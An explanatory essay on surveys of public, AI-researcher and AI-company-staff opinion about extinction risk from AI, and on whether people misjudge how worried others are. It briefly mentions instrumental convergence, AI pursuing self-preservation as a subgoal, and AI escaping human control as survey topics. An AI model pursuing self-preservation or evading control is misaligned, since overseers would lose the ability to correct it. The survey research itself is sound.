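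Open answers understate how many people take a risk seriously, because each person can name only three. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to kill everyone, but that nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are even more likely to, would not name AI and so would not be counted as aware. Asking for the single most likely cause of human extinction is even stricter. In April 2023, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. People who did not give AI as an answer to either question may still be concerned about it.

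### Changing the words and keeping the question

Pollsters can isolate the effect of wording by showing different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov did this with a proposed six-month pause on some AI development:

- One group read only the question, and 57% supported a pause while 22% opposed it.
- Another group first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in an open letter. Support was 61%, with 19% opposed.
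- The remaining group read about the letter and also about critics who said it overstated the risks and threatened AI's benefits. Support was 60%, with 20% opposed.

Each group had only about 330 people, so differences of this size could be chance. YouGov's much larger first poll, earlier that month and soon after the letter came out, used the wording that mentioned the letter but no critics, and 69% supported a pause. The same wording gave results eight points apart in the two polls, twice the largest gap between the three versions. News coverage or the preceding questions probably mattered more than the wording. Rethink Priorities also mentioned leaders on both sides, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one every time.

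Giving people more detail about the dangers also made little difference. In the Clearer Thinking study, half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each of 16 possible problems with AI, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence warned that it could end all life on earth. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4. That difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

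A comparison with other dangers can matter more. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities tested the Center for AI Safety's new statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". An estimated 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a new sample explained their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, and many of them objected to the comparison with nuclear war. About 22% said AI was not a threat yet. Only 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and some of those wanted action on its other risks.

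In April 2023, 60% of Americans under 30 told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. Yet two months later, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to reject the statement. Many young people may fear extinction from AI but object to the statement ranking it beside dangers they fear more. Younger people who disagreed with the statement were also more likely than older ones to say that other problems came first, and respondents often named climate change.

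People also picture different things when they read "AI". For Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an AI interviewer asked 500 US adults in October 2025 what they had in mind when they judged whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Most had thought of their own use of tools such as ChatGPT, and 62% of that group said the benefits were greater, while 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, 31% said the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed. The survey didn't randomly assign people to think about tools or society, and those who already disliked AI may have been quicker to think of society, so Second Raven goes too far in concluding that what people had in mind entirely determined their answer.

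Describing AI in a survey question can lead people to picture one kind of AI. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of people expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities asked without that phrase a few months later and found 48%, though it also offered more finely graded answers. Changing only the name seems to matter less. In a 2018 experiment that GovAI describes, people were equally likely to agree that the technology needs careful management whether they read about AI, robots or both. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that this held after the researchers allowed for people who gave no answer. But 83% agreed overall, which left little room for the name to make a difference.

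### Do people tell pollsters what they think?

All these answers are stated opinions. Rethink Priorities notes that embarrassment could distort them in either direction, because someone might play down a fear of AI to avoid seeming unhinged, or exaggerate it to avoid seeming naive. Even by telephone, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents expressed some concern, so admitting to mild concern can't be very embarrassing, though saying that AI will probably kill everyone might be.

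Researchers can estimate how many people hold an embarrassing view without asking anyone to admit to it. The method is called a list experiment, and it works like this:

1. The researchers write four harmless statements, such as "I prefer tea to coffee", and divide their respondents into two groups at random.
2. The first group reads the four statements. Each person reports how many she agrees with, but not which ones. The average is 2.1.
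3. The second group reads the same four statements and a sensitive one, such as "AI will probably wipe out humanity". The average is 2.6.
4. Because the groups are random, the second group would also have agreed with about 2.1 of the harmless statements. The extra 0.5 comes from the sensitive one.
5. Everyone who agrees with the sensitive statement adds one to her count, and everyone else adds nothing. An average increase of 0.5 therefore means that about half the group agrees.

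A person who answers "three" doesn't reveal her view of AI. Only someone who agrees with all five statements or with none reveals it, so researchers choose harmless statements such that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them. If 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement when asked directly, the researchers conclude that about 20% of the public hold the view but hide it.

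The protection makes the estimate less precise, because people's counts also vary with their answers to the harmless statements. If individual counts have a standard deviation of one statement, a list experiment needs about 16,000 respondents to match the three-point margin of error of an ordinary poll of 1,000. The method also fails if people count carelessly, or if the sensitive statement changes how they judge the others.

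Populace, a Massachusetts think tank, has run several studies comparing direct answers with list experiments. In the latest, *Private Opinion in America 2025*, 35% of Americans said directly that society is mostly fair, but the list experiment put the share who believed it at 11%. YouGov surveyed 19,879 people for Populace's 2024 study. Axios' *America's secret opinions* reports that 27% of Democrats said they supported defunding the police, while 3% supported it in private. People can also understate a view. In an earlier Populace study, 48% of those aged 30 to 44 said that parents should have more influence over school curriculums, while 74% thought so in private.

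If fear of AI were as sensitive as these topics, direct polls could be wrong by 20 points or more. But some of Populace's private figures change suspiciously fast. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of political independents who privately believed that most people can be trusted fell from 51% to 27%, while their direct answers hardly changed. Populace interprets this as a real loss of trust that people concealed, but random error in a small subgroup could produce the same pattern.

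None of the main findings Populace lists from its 2022, 2024 and 2025 studies concerns AI. The polls on extinction described so far all asked people directly, so they can't show whether Americans hide a fear of AI or exaggerate it.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities tried a simpler check by asking people what share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The theory was that people who are embarrassed to admit they hold a view will attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents said they held this view. A few people may have been hiding it, but respondents may equally have overestimated how common it was or struggled with an unfamiliar kind of question. Rethink Priorities says it cannot tell which.

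### How widespread is the concern?

Whether concern is widespread enough for pluralistic ignorance depends on what counts as concern. In 2023, only about one American in eleven expected extinction within ten years, but a majority wanted someone to guard against it, judging by the 59% who agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement.

The looser meaning suits the advocates' claim better. An official can think extinction unlikely and still want a law against the riskiest AI development, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Polls of the American public support this version of the claim fairly well, at least as a measure of stated opinion. The evidence would be stronger if a list experiment gave a similar figure and fewer people agreed with contradictory predictions.

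Researchers who study second-order beliefs have to compare people's guesses about others with answers to the same question. The average guess of 18% was twice the actual share, 9%, who thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The same guess looks far too low compared with the 46% who told YouGov that month that they were concerned, and a campaigner could present it as proof that Americans underestimate each other's fear. Only the comparison with the 9% is fair, because both figures are about the same prediction.

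## What AI researchers and company staff say about extinction

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and half put the chance at 5% or more. In 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI, and only 3% named existential risk, which the team defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Some people cite the first result to argue that experts are worried about extinction, and others cite the second to argue that they are not.

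### A one-in-twenty chance

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the AI Impacts survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed about 18,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before. They offered each a $50 reward, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Nearly all of the participants estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if machines came to outperform humans at every task. Each also answered one of three questions that were more direct, chosen at random.

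| Outcome that researchers judged | Answers | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19% |

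The averages are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. None of the questions covers extinction alone, since people could survive and still permanently lose control of their future.

In the last row of the table, the median for extinction through losing control of AI is 10%, twice the 5% median for extinction from AI in general, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Because respondents were assigned questions at random, the wording probably caused the difference, much as naming a cause seems to have raised concern in YouGov's April 2023 poll. AI Impacts had found the same two medians in 2022.

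Estimates of this kind can be very unstable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave answers nearly a million times apart, depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. Researchers' training with numbers may reduce this effect, but their 5% is still a rough figure.

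Some researchers object to the survey's whole approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Only the first question in the table requires that assumption, and the medians for the others are no lower. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that some of the survey's money came from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on the dangers of AI.

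Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers several criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest. Researchers who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result was not caused by worried researchers being more likely to respond. It is a weaker response to van Erven, because someone who has hardly considered a question may write 5% simply because they have no better number.

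Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University was asked almost the same question as the researchers. Before the event began, the audience's median answer was in the range of 40–60%. The audience answered more than two years after the researchers, and the wording differed slightly, but neither difference is likely to explain a tenfold gap.

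The researchers were also less pessimistic than the American public, whose median estimate in Rethink Priorities' survey of June 2023 was about 15%.

### What worries them most

In the summer of 2024, the UCL team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,718 people answered the open question about their greatest worry. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 topics, assigning up to three topics to each answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

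Karanam, who did most of the team's sorting, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers are not concerned about it. That doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would imply that 93% of AI researchers are unconcerned about jobs.

The 3% also depends on how the team divided the answers into topics. Karanam notes that a larger group worried about controlling future AI or about its "alignment", meaning getting it to act in line with human values and interests. The team counted alignment and control as a separate topic, at 4.0%, and human disempowerment as another, at 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these add up to at most 8.4%, nearly as much as misinformation. Some of the answers about alignment may concern ordinary systems that make important decisions today, so the share of people who were thinking of a severe long-term danger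 was probably between 3% and 8.4%.

The two surveys are compatible. A researcher who is sure that criminals will use AI for fraud, and who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, would answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "malicious use" to UCL.

In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of researchers said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of 11 possible problems over the next 30 years. About two thirds thought good outcomes from machines that outperform humans were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public.

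Most researchers in 2023 did not dismiss the possibility of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Few considered it their main worry, though, and the evidence does not show that most expected it.

Most of the people invited to each survey did not take part. Grace criticises UCL's survey for a 4% response rate, while UCL reports 7.6%. The 7.6% figure matches the number of people who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses that the team analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations. AI Impacts had a 15% response rate, partly because it paid participants.

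Both are also old for this field, and opinion may have changed since. In 2023, 35% of researchers told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

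### Should researchers be concerned?

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), produced a much higher figure, with 78% of AI experts agreeing that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that funded the study.

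Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, too few to explain the result. Even if all of them agreed with the statement, about three quarters of the other respondents must have agreed too. But experts who already cared about the subject may have been more willing to reply.

The statement is also easy to agree with, even for someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Most people would agree that bridge engineers should be concerned about collapses, but few expect the next bridge to collapse. In the same survey, 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. "Catastrophic" also covers disasters far less severe than extinction.

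Field argues that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. His main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. He writes that only 21% of experts had heard of it, but in his data 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

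Experts who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and may exist because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also gave each participant a short text to read, usually a warning about advanced technology, and found no clear change in their views. A few pages may be too little to change an expert's mind, but the result still gives advocates little reason to expect that explaining the concepts would be enough.

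### Experts and the public

The Pew Research Center has put the same questions to about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 American adults. According to Wiblin's interview with Pew's Eileen Yam for 80,000 Hours, the two groups are far apart on most topics. Among the public, 56% were highly concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25% of experts. About half of the experts would trust AI to make important decisions, compared with 13% of the public.

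None of the comparisons Yam describes is about extinction. Trust in AI's decisions comes closest, because people who hand over important decisions give up some control. But a respondent could just as well have been thinking of a loan application. When Pew asked the public to describe AI's risks in their own words, a notable share mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam suspects that films prepared people to fear AI in a way they never feared smartphones.

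The gap on jobs therefore can't show that experts worry less than the public about extinction, although the 2023 estimates suggest that they did. In UCL's comparison with a survey of the British public, researchers and the public disagreed more about AI's benefits than about its harms. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime from a list of possible harms. But 36% of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

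### What researchers think others believe

Researchers would show pluralistic ignorance only if they misjudged each other's fears. AI Impacts came close to testing this when it asked 671 respondents about other people's views, including how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Only 44% said "not much", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot".

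Researchers' forecasts varied widely, so many of them were right to think that their own differed from the typical one. AI Impacts also didn't ask whether researchers thought their colleagues expected such machines sooner or later than they themselves did, so it's unclear whether the group shared a mistake like that of the Princeton students who thought themselves unusual.

The other question was how far people's concerns about future risks from AI stem from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This measures what researchers think of the concerns, not how common they think the concerns are. It may still affect the perceived norm, because a researcher who often hears colleagues blame such fears on ignorance may keep her own to herself, even though about half of those colleagues would give extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance.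 Grace and colleagues suspect that respondents were thinking of the general public's concerns, so she might be misreading her peers.

UCL asked researchers whether the public worries too much about AI's risks, and those who worked in firms were more likely than others to say it does. Their answers depended on how much they thought the public worries, which UCL did not ask. When Pew asked about behaviour, nearly 80% of experts thought that people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of adults said they do. The experts may be closer to the truth, since Yam points out that people don't always notice when they are using AI.

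The Forecasting Research Institute uses a better design in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed in line with a "rapid" scenario. Their average prediction was 23%, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Once the panel answers, the institute can compare the prediction with the real share. The institute at first presented the 23% as the experts' own probability of rapid progress, an easy mistake to make, and corrected this after readers objected.

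LEAP's question is about how experts will answer a future question on the pace of AI. None of these surveys shows whether researchers overestimate or underestimate their colleagues' current fear of extinction. AI Impacts could find out by asking respondents to guess the median answer to its extinction question. If most guessed 1% and the actual median was 5%, researchers would be underestimating their colleagues' fear.

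### Staff at AI companies

People who build the most advanced AI may know more about its dangers than anyone else, but they also have more reasons to be careful about what they say. An employee with valuable shares may play the dangers down. She may also talk them up, because a dangerous technology sounds like a powerful one. About a quarter of Americans in Politico's poll thought such warnings were marketing. Out of loyalty, an employee may raise worries only inside the company, and a confidentiality agreement may stop her from describing the test results that caused them.

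Anonymous surveys remove some of this pressure, and they show little difference between industry and academia. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both. In UCL's survey, researchers in the two sectors were about equally likely to name existential risk as their greatest worry, although those in firms named hype more often (7% against 4%). But "industry" includes people who build fraud detectors for banks, and neither survey reports separate results for the few companies at the frontier. Worried people may also leave those companies, or join them to make AI safer, so even a perfect survey of current staff would not show how working there affects opinion.

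In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it. A few individuals have gone further. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10%, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

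More than a thousand signers are hard to dismiss as a fringe, but the count doesn't show what share of staff agree. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers, or never seen the statement. Signing was also safer than it might look, because the statement does not mention extinction, it calls for government action without calling for any company to stop, and junior staff could see that senior people had signed.

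John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. An employee who reads the list of signatories learns that many colleagues share this view. The organisers published no record of how many signatures staff had expected, so it is unknown whether the number surprised anyone.

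## Whether people misjudge how worried others are about AI

Some advocates argue that campaigners no longer need to persuade the public that AI is dangerous. They believe most people are already worried, and the problem is that these people don't realize they are in the majority.

Polls support the first half of this argument if mild concern counts. The second half is about what people think others believe, which researchers have rarely measured for AI. The only such measurement discussed here that concerns extinction comes from Rethink Priorities' survey of April 2023. Americans overestimated how many others expected extinction within ten years, which is the opposite of what advocates suppose. But this was a single question about a view that few people held, and it is more than three years old. No published survey seems to have asked people how many others are concerned about extinction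 and compared their guesses with answers to the same question. The other evidence on AI is about regulation, the speed of progress, enthusiasm for AI tools and catastrophe more broadly.

### What AI researchers guess about each other

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that led to chatbots. It reports results for 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. For each of a series of statements, respondents said whether they agreed, then guessed what share of the field agreed, choosing from five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%.

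About 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues point out large misjudgements on many other questions but mention none on this one. On whether governments should regulate NLP systems, 41% said yes, and the average guess of that share was accurate. But the guesses varied widely, and 31% of respondents guessed that no more than a fifth of the field wanted regulation. Any of them who favoured regulation greatly underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them, although many of the low guesses may have come from opponents.

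The largest error was on a technical question. 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents guessed 47% on average. Michael and colleagues suspect that popular discussion of large models did not reflect what most researchers thought. This fits Miller's account of large groups, whose members judge one another by the most visible people. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were no more accurate than the rest.

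Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 people who work on AI alignment, mostly recruited through the online forum LessWrong. Respondents gave their own views and guessed their colleagues' views, which they overestimated as more urgent and uncompromising than they were. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can, within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly believed that the community saw safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible. However, they correctly judged which lines of research their colleagues found promising.

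### People also underestimate enthusiasm

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, found that participants consistently underestimated how positively other people view AI in general. This lowered their own intention to adopt AI, and the effects were of medium size. The paper combines an online survey of 309 people with three laboratory experiments on 261, 247 and 253 people.

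Two beliefs explained part of the link: perceived risk and outcome efficacy, which broadly means confidence that an action will achieve the desired result. A man who thinks his colleagues dislike an AI tool may infer that it is unsafe or works badly, and so decide against using it. Some participants may simply have wanted to fit in, which could explain some of the rest. The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show that anyone went on to use AI less.

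The result complicates the advocates' claim. People who underestimate enthusiasm for AI presumably think the public is more hostile to it than it is. A worried person who believes this should expect sympathetic listeners, so something else would have to explain her silence. The paper also suggests using norm correction, which means telling people truthfully what others think, to promote acceptance of AI. An AI company could run such a campaign as easily as a safety group, and because perceived risk was part of the mechanism, the company's message might make people less worried.

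But people can underestimate both enthusiasm and worry. Suppose that in a town of 100 adults, 60 like AI tools and 60 fear that AI could end humanity. At least 20 of them must do both, since a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear more advanced AI. If everyone thinks the typical neighbour rarely thinks about AI, they might guess that only 40 like the tools and only 40 are afraid. Both guesses would be 20 too low. Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or more excited could not reveal this, because respondents have to weigh the two feelings against each other.

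People may also think that others use AI more than they approve of it. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people expected others to use AI communication tools more often than they would themselves. Someone could believe this and still underestimate how much others like AI.

Managers seem to make the opposite mistake about enthusiasm. Lovich, Meier and Taylor (2025), in *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong*, report that 76% of executives believed their employees were enthusiastic about AI, while 31% of employees without managerial duties were. The 76% is a share of executives, not their estimate of how many employees are enthusiastic, so the 45-point difference doesn't measure how much they overestimated enthusiasm. An executive who thought 55% of her staff were enthusiastic could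 have been among the 76%. Still, most executives were wrong about how most employees felt, perhaps because enthusiastic employees are the ones who talk to them about AI.

### Climate change as a comparison

Researchers have measured what people think others believe far more thoroughly for climate change than for AI. The climate findings may not apply to AI, since public opinion on AI is newer and may be less settled.

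In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies to limit it. They compared the guesses with polls that Yale researchers ran the same year, using the same survey company and policy descriptions. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported each policy, but respondents guessed about 40% on average. For each question, roughly eight or nine in ten respondents guessed too low.

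Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', as expected if people project their own views. But even Democrats guessed, on average, that fewer than half of Americans were worried or supported each policy. People were no more accurate about their own state than about the country. Supporters of these policies outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but Americans in both parties believed nearly the reverse. Advocates think people misjudge public opinion on AI in the same way.

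Andre and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Some 69% were willing to give 1% of their household income to fight climate change, but on average respondents guessed that only 43% of their compatriots were. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) uses the same data and shows that the gap varied widely between countries. It was 12 points in Thailand and 44 in Guinea. Guesses were higher in countries where more people were willing to pay, so respondents had some idea of what their compatriots thought. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that people in 11 countries also underestimated how many others believe that humans cause climate change.

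Later work found both overestimates and underestimates. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes experiments in Germany and the United States by Kevin Tiede and colleagues. In one, 37% of participants said they were willing to give 1% of their income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did so when they had the chance. Participants guessed that 34% were willing and that 23% gave, so they were nearly right about stated willingness but greatly overestimated how many gave. In another experiment, participants underestimated support for popular climate policies and overestimated support for unpopular ones.

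*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, an earlier version of the paper, reports five experiments with 5,081 participants and concludes that pluralistic ignorance about the climate may be "less consequential than previously thought". The distinction between opinions and actions could matter a great deal for campaigners on AI. If people overestimate how many others have written to a politician about extinction, publishing the true number may discourage them from writing.

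### Guessing towards the middle

In the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published*, Tiede suggests that part of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance may come from how people estimate any proportion. This is the main statistical objection to the advocates' claim, and it applies to every study in which people estimate percentages.

Suppose a man has discussed AI with four friends, and all four are worried. He knows that four friends are a small sample and that few opinions are unanimous, so he guesses that perhaps 70% of the country is worried, not all of it. If none of his friends were worried, he would sensibly guess more than zero. The less he knows, the closer to the middle he should guess. Guessing this way makes people more accurate overall, but it also leads them to underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities.

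Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, express the idea as a formula. They assume that people think about a proportion *p* in terms of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), on a logarithmic scale. On this scale 50% is zero, majorities are positive and minorities are negative. A person's guess is a weighted average of what she has perceived and what she would expect of any proportion:

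log-odds of the guess = γ × log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + (1 − γ) × log δ

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives her own information, and δ is the odds of the proportion she would expect if she knew nothing about the topic. If she would expect 50%, δ is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the second term disappears. If γ is also one half, the log-odds of her guess are half those of the true figure.

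Take the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival:

1. The odds are 0.73/0.27, or 2.70, and the natural logarithm of 2.70 is 0.99.
2. Half of 0.99 is 0.50, which corresponds to odds of 1.64.
3. Odds of 1.64 are equivalent to 1.64/2.64, or 62%.

A true 20% has odds of 0.25. Halving the log-odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds, which gives odds of 0.5, or 33%. In this example, everyone perceives the true figures correctly and nobody hides a view out of social pressure. A researcher who compared only the true 73% with the estimated 62% might still conclude that Americans underestimate each other's fear of AI by 11 points.

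The formula describes real guesses well. Landy and colleagues applied it to a 2014 Ipsos survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated what share of their country was Muslim, Christian, unemployed, over 65 and so on. People overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases. Allowing for the pull towards the middle reduced the typical error from 17 points to 6. YouGov found the same pattern among Americans, who guessed on average that 30% of adults are gay or lesbian when the true figure is about 3%. Halving the log-odds would produce a much weaker pull than this, so one half is only an illustrative value.

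Allowing for the pull can reverse a conclusion. People in all 14 countries overestimated the number of immigrants, which commentators had blamed on fear or alarming news coverage. But in most of these countries, the guesses were lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. The same may be true of Americans' 2023 guess about how many others expected extinction. If people halve the log-odds, a true share of 9% becomes a guess of 24%. Americans guessed 18%, which was too high but lower than the formula predicts.

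Researchers disagree about whether the error arises only when people turn an impression into a number. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority*, restated the case for the formula. In a reply, Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that people notice and remember members of rare groups more readily, and so see those groups as larger even before a pollster asks. The disagreement matters for silence about AI because the error could discourage people from speaking only if it affects what they believe about their neighbours, not just the numbers they give in a survey.

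### What the objection leaves unexplained

A pull towards 50% can make people underestimate the size of a majority, but not mistake it for a minority. People who guessed 62% would still know that most Americans are concerned. Advocates say that the worried majority doesn't know it is a majority, which would be true only if guesses were below 50%, as they were in the climate studies.

| What people estimated | True share | Average guess | Guess if people halve the log-odds |
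|---|---|---|---|
| Support for renewable energy on public land (Sparkman and colleagues) | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| Support for a carbon tax (Sparkman and colleagues) | 67% | 37% | 59% |
| Willingness to give 1% of income, 125 countries (Powdthavee and Geiger) | 69% | 43% | 60% |
| Willingness to give 1% of income to WWF (Milligan) | 37% | 34% | 43% |
| Actual donations to WWF (Milligan) | 4% | 23% | 17% |
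| NLP researchers who want more use of other sciences (Michael and colleagues) | 82% | 53% | 68% |
| NLP researchers who think scaling is enough (Michael and colleagues) | 17% | 47% | 31% |

In the first three rows, the average guess is at least 16 points below the figure in the last column. The formula can produce guesses this low only if people start from an expectation well under 50%. For the carbon tax, where the true figure is 67% and the guess is 37%, they would have to start from about 14%. It would be strange to expect proportions in general to be that low, so this starting point makes more sense as a belief that Americans don't support climate policy, which is a misperceived norm.

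Part of the gap may come from how surveys measure opinion. The guesses in Sparkman's survey clustered around 50% and 25%, perhaps because many people picked round numbers. Polls may also overstate support, since some respondents agree with whatever a pollster proposes. Someone who guesses that 40% of Americans support a carbon tax may be thinking only of those who would still support it once they had to pay, and could be right about that group. The same ambiguity would affect a survey about AI. Many of the 73% who are concerned about human survival are only somewhat concerned, and few voters rank AI among their main issues. A guess of 40% might be a fair estimate of how many people are seriously worried.

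The researchers' guesses about scaling are higher than the formula with halved log-odds predicts, which suggests that groups within AI can also misread their own norms. Berg's respondents rated how far the community agreed with each statement instead of estimating percentages, and they still wrongly thought the community expected AGI within five years.

Projection can also make the average guess understate a majority, even when the majority's own members judge its size correctly or overestimate it. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* tested whether people share the same concepts of things such as animals and politicians. Participants tended to believe that about two thirds of others agreed with them, almost regardless of how many did. If 73% of Americans are concerned about extinction and they project in the same way, the concerned will guess that 67% of people are concerned, and the unconcerned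 will guess 33%. The average guess will then be 58%, well below 73%, even though every concerned person knows that most people are concerned. Only the guesses of concerned people can show whether they feel alone, and the overall average mixes those with the guesses of people who have no worry to hide.

### Telling a misread norm from a cautious guess

Asking about a minority view is the simplest way to separate the two explanations. In October 2026, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. If people only guess towards the middle, they will overestimate this figure, guessing about 41% if they halve the log-odds. If they believe that others are less worried than they are, they may well guess below 33%. Both explanations predict an underestimate for a majority view, so a campaigner who asks only about the view held by 73% can't tell which is right.

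Researchers can also ask respondents to guess neutral facts, such as how many Americans are left-handed or own a pet. Nobody feels social pressure about these questions, so the errors show how strongly each respondent pulls her guesses towards the middle. Researchers can then predict what she would guess about how many people worry about AI if she had perceived the true figure, and compare that with her actual guess.

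Researchers can also ask a second group how many Americans are *not* concerned. If the first group's average guess is that 40% are concerned, and this is what people believe, the second group should guess about 60%. If the second group also guesses 40%, people are probably choosing a low number whenever they are unsure.

A survey to settle the matter for AI could combine these checks:

1. The researchers recruit 2,000 American adults at random. Each says how concerned she is that AI could threaten human survival and how high she thinks the risk of extinction is. She also says whether she likes using AI tools.
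2. Each person guesses how many of the other respondents gave each answer. The wording is identical, so the researchers have a true figure for every guess. Half of the sample guesses before answering for themselves, in case the order matters.
3. A random half guesses how many people are concerned, and the other half guesses how many are not.
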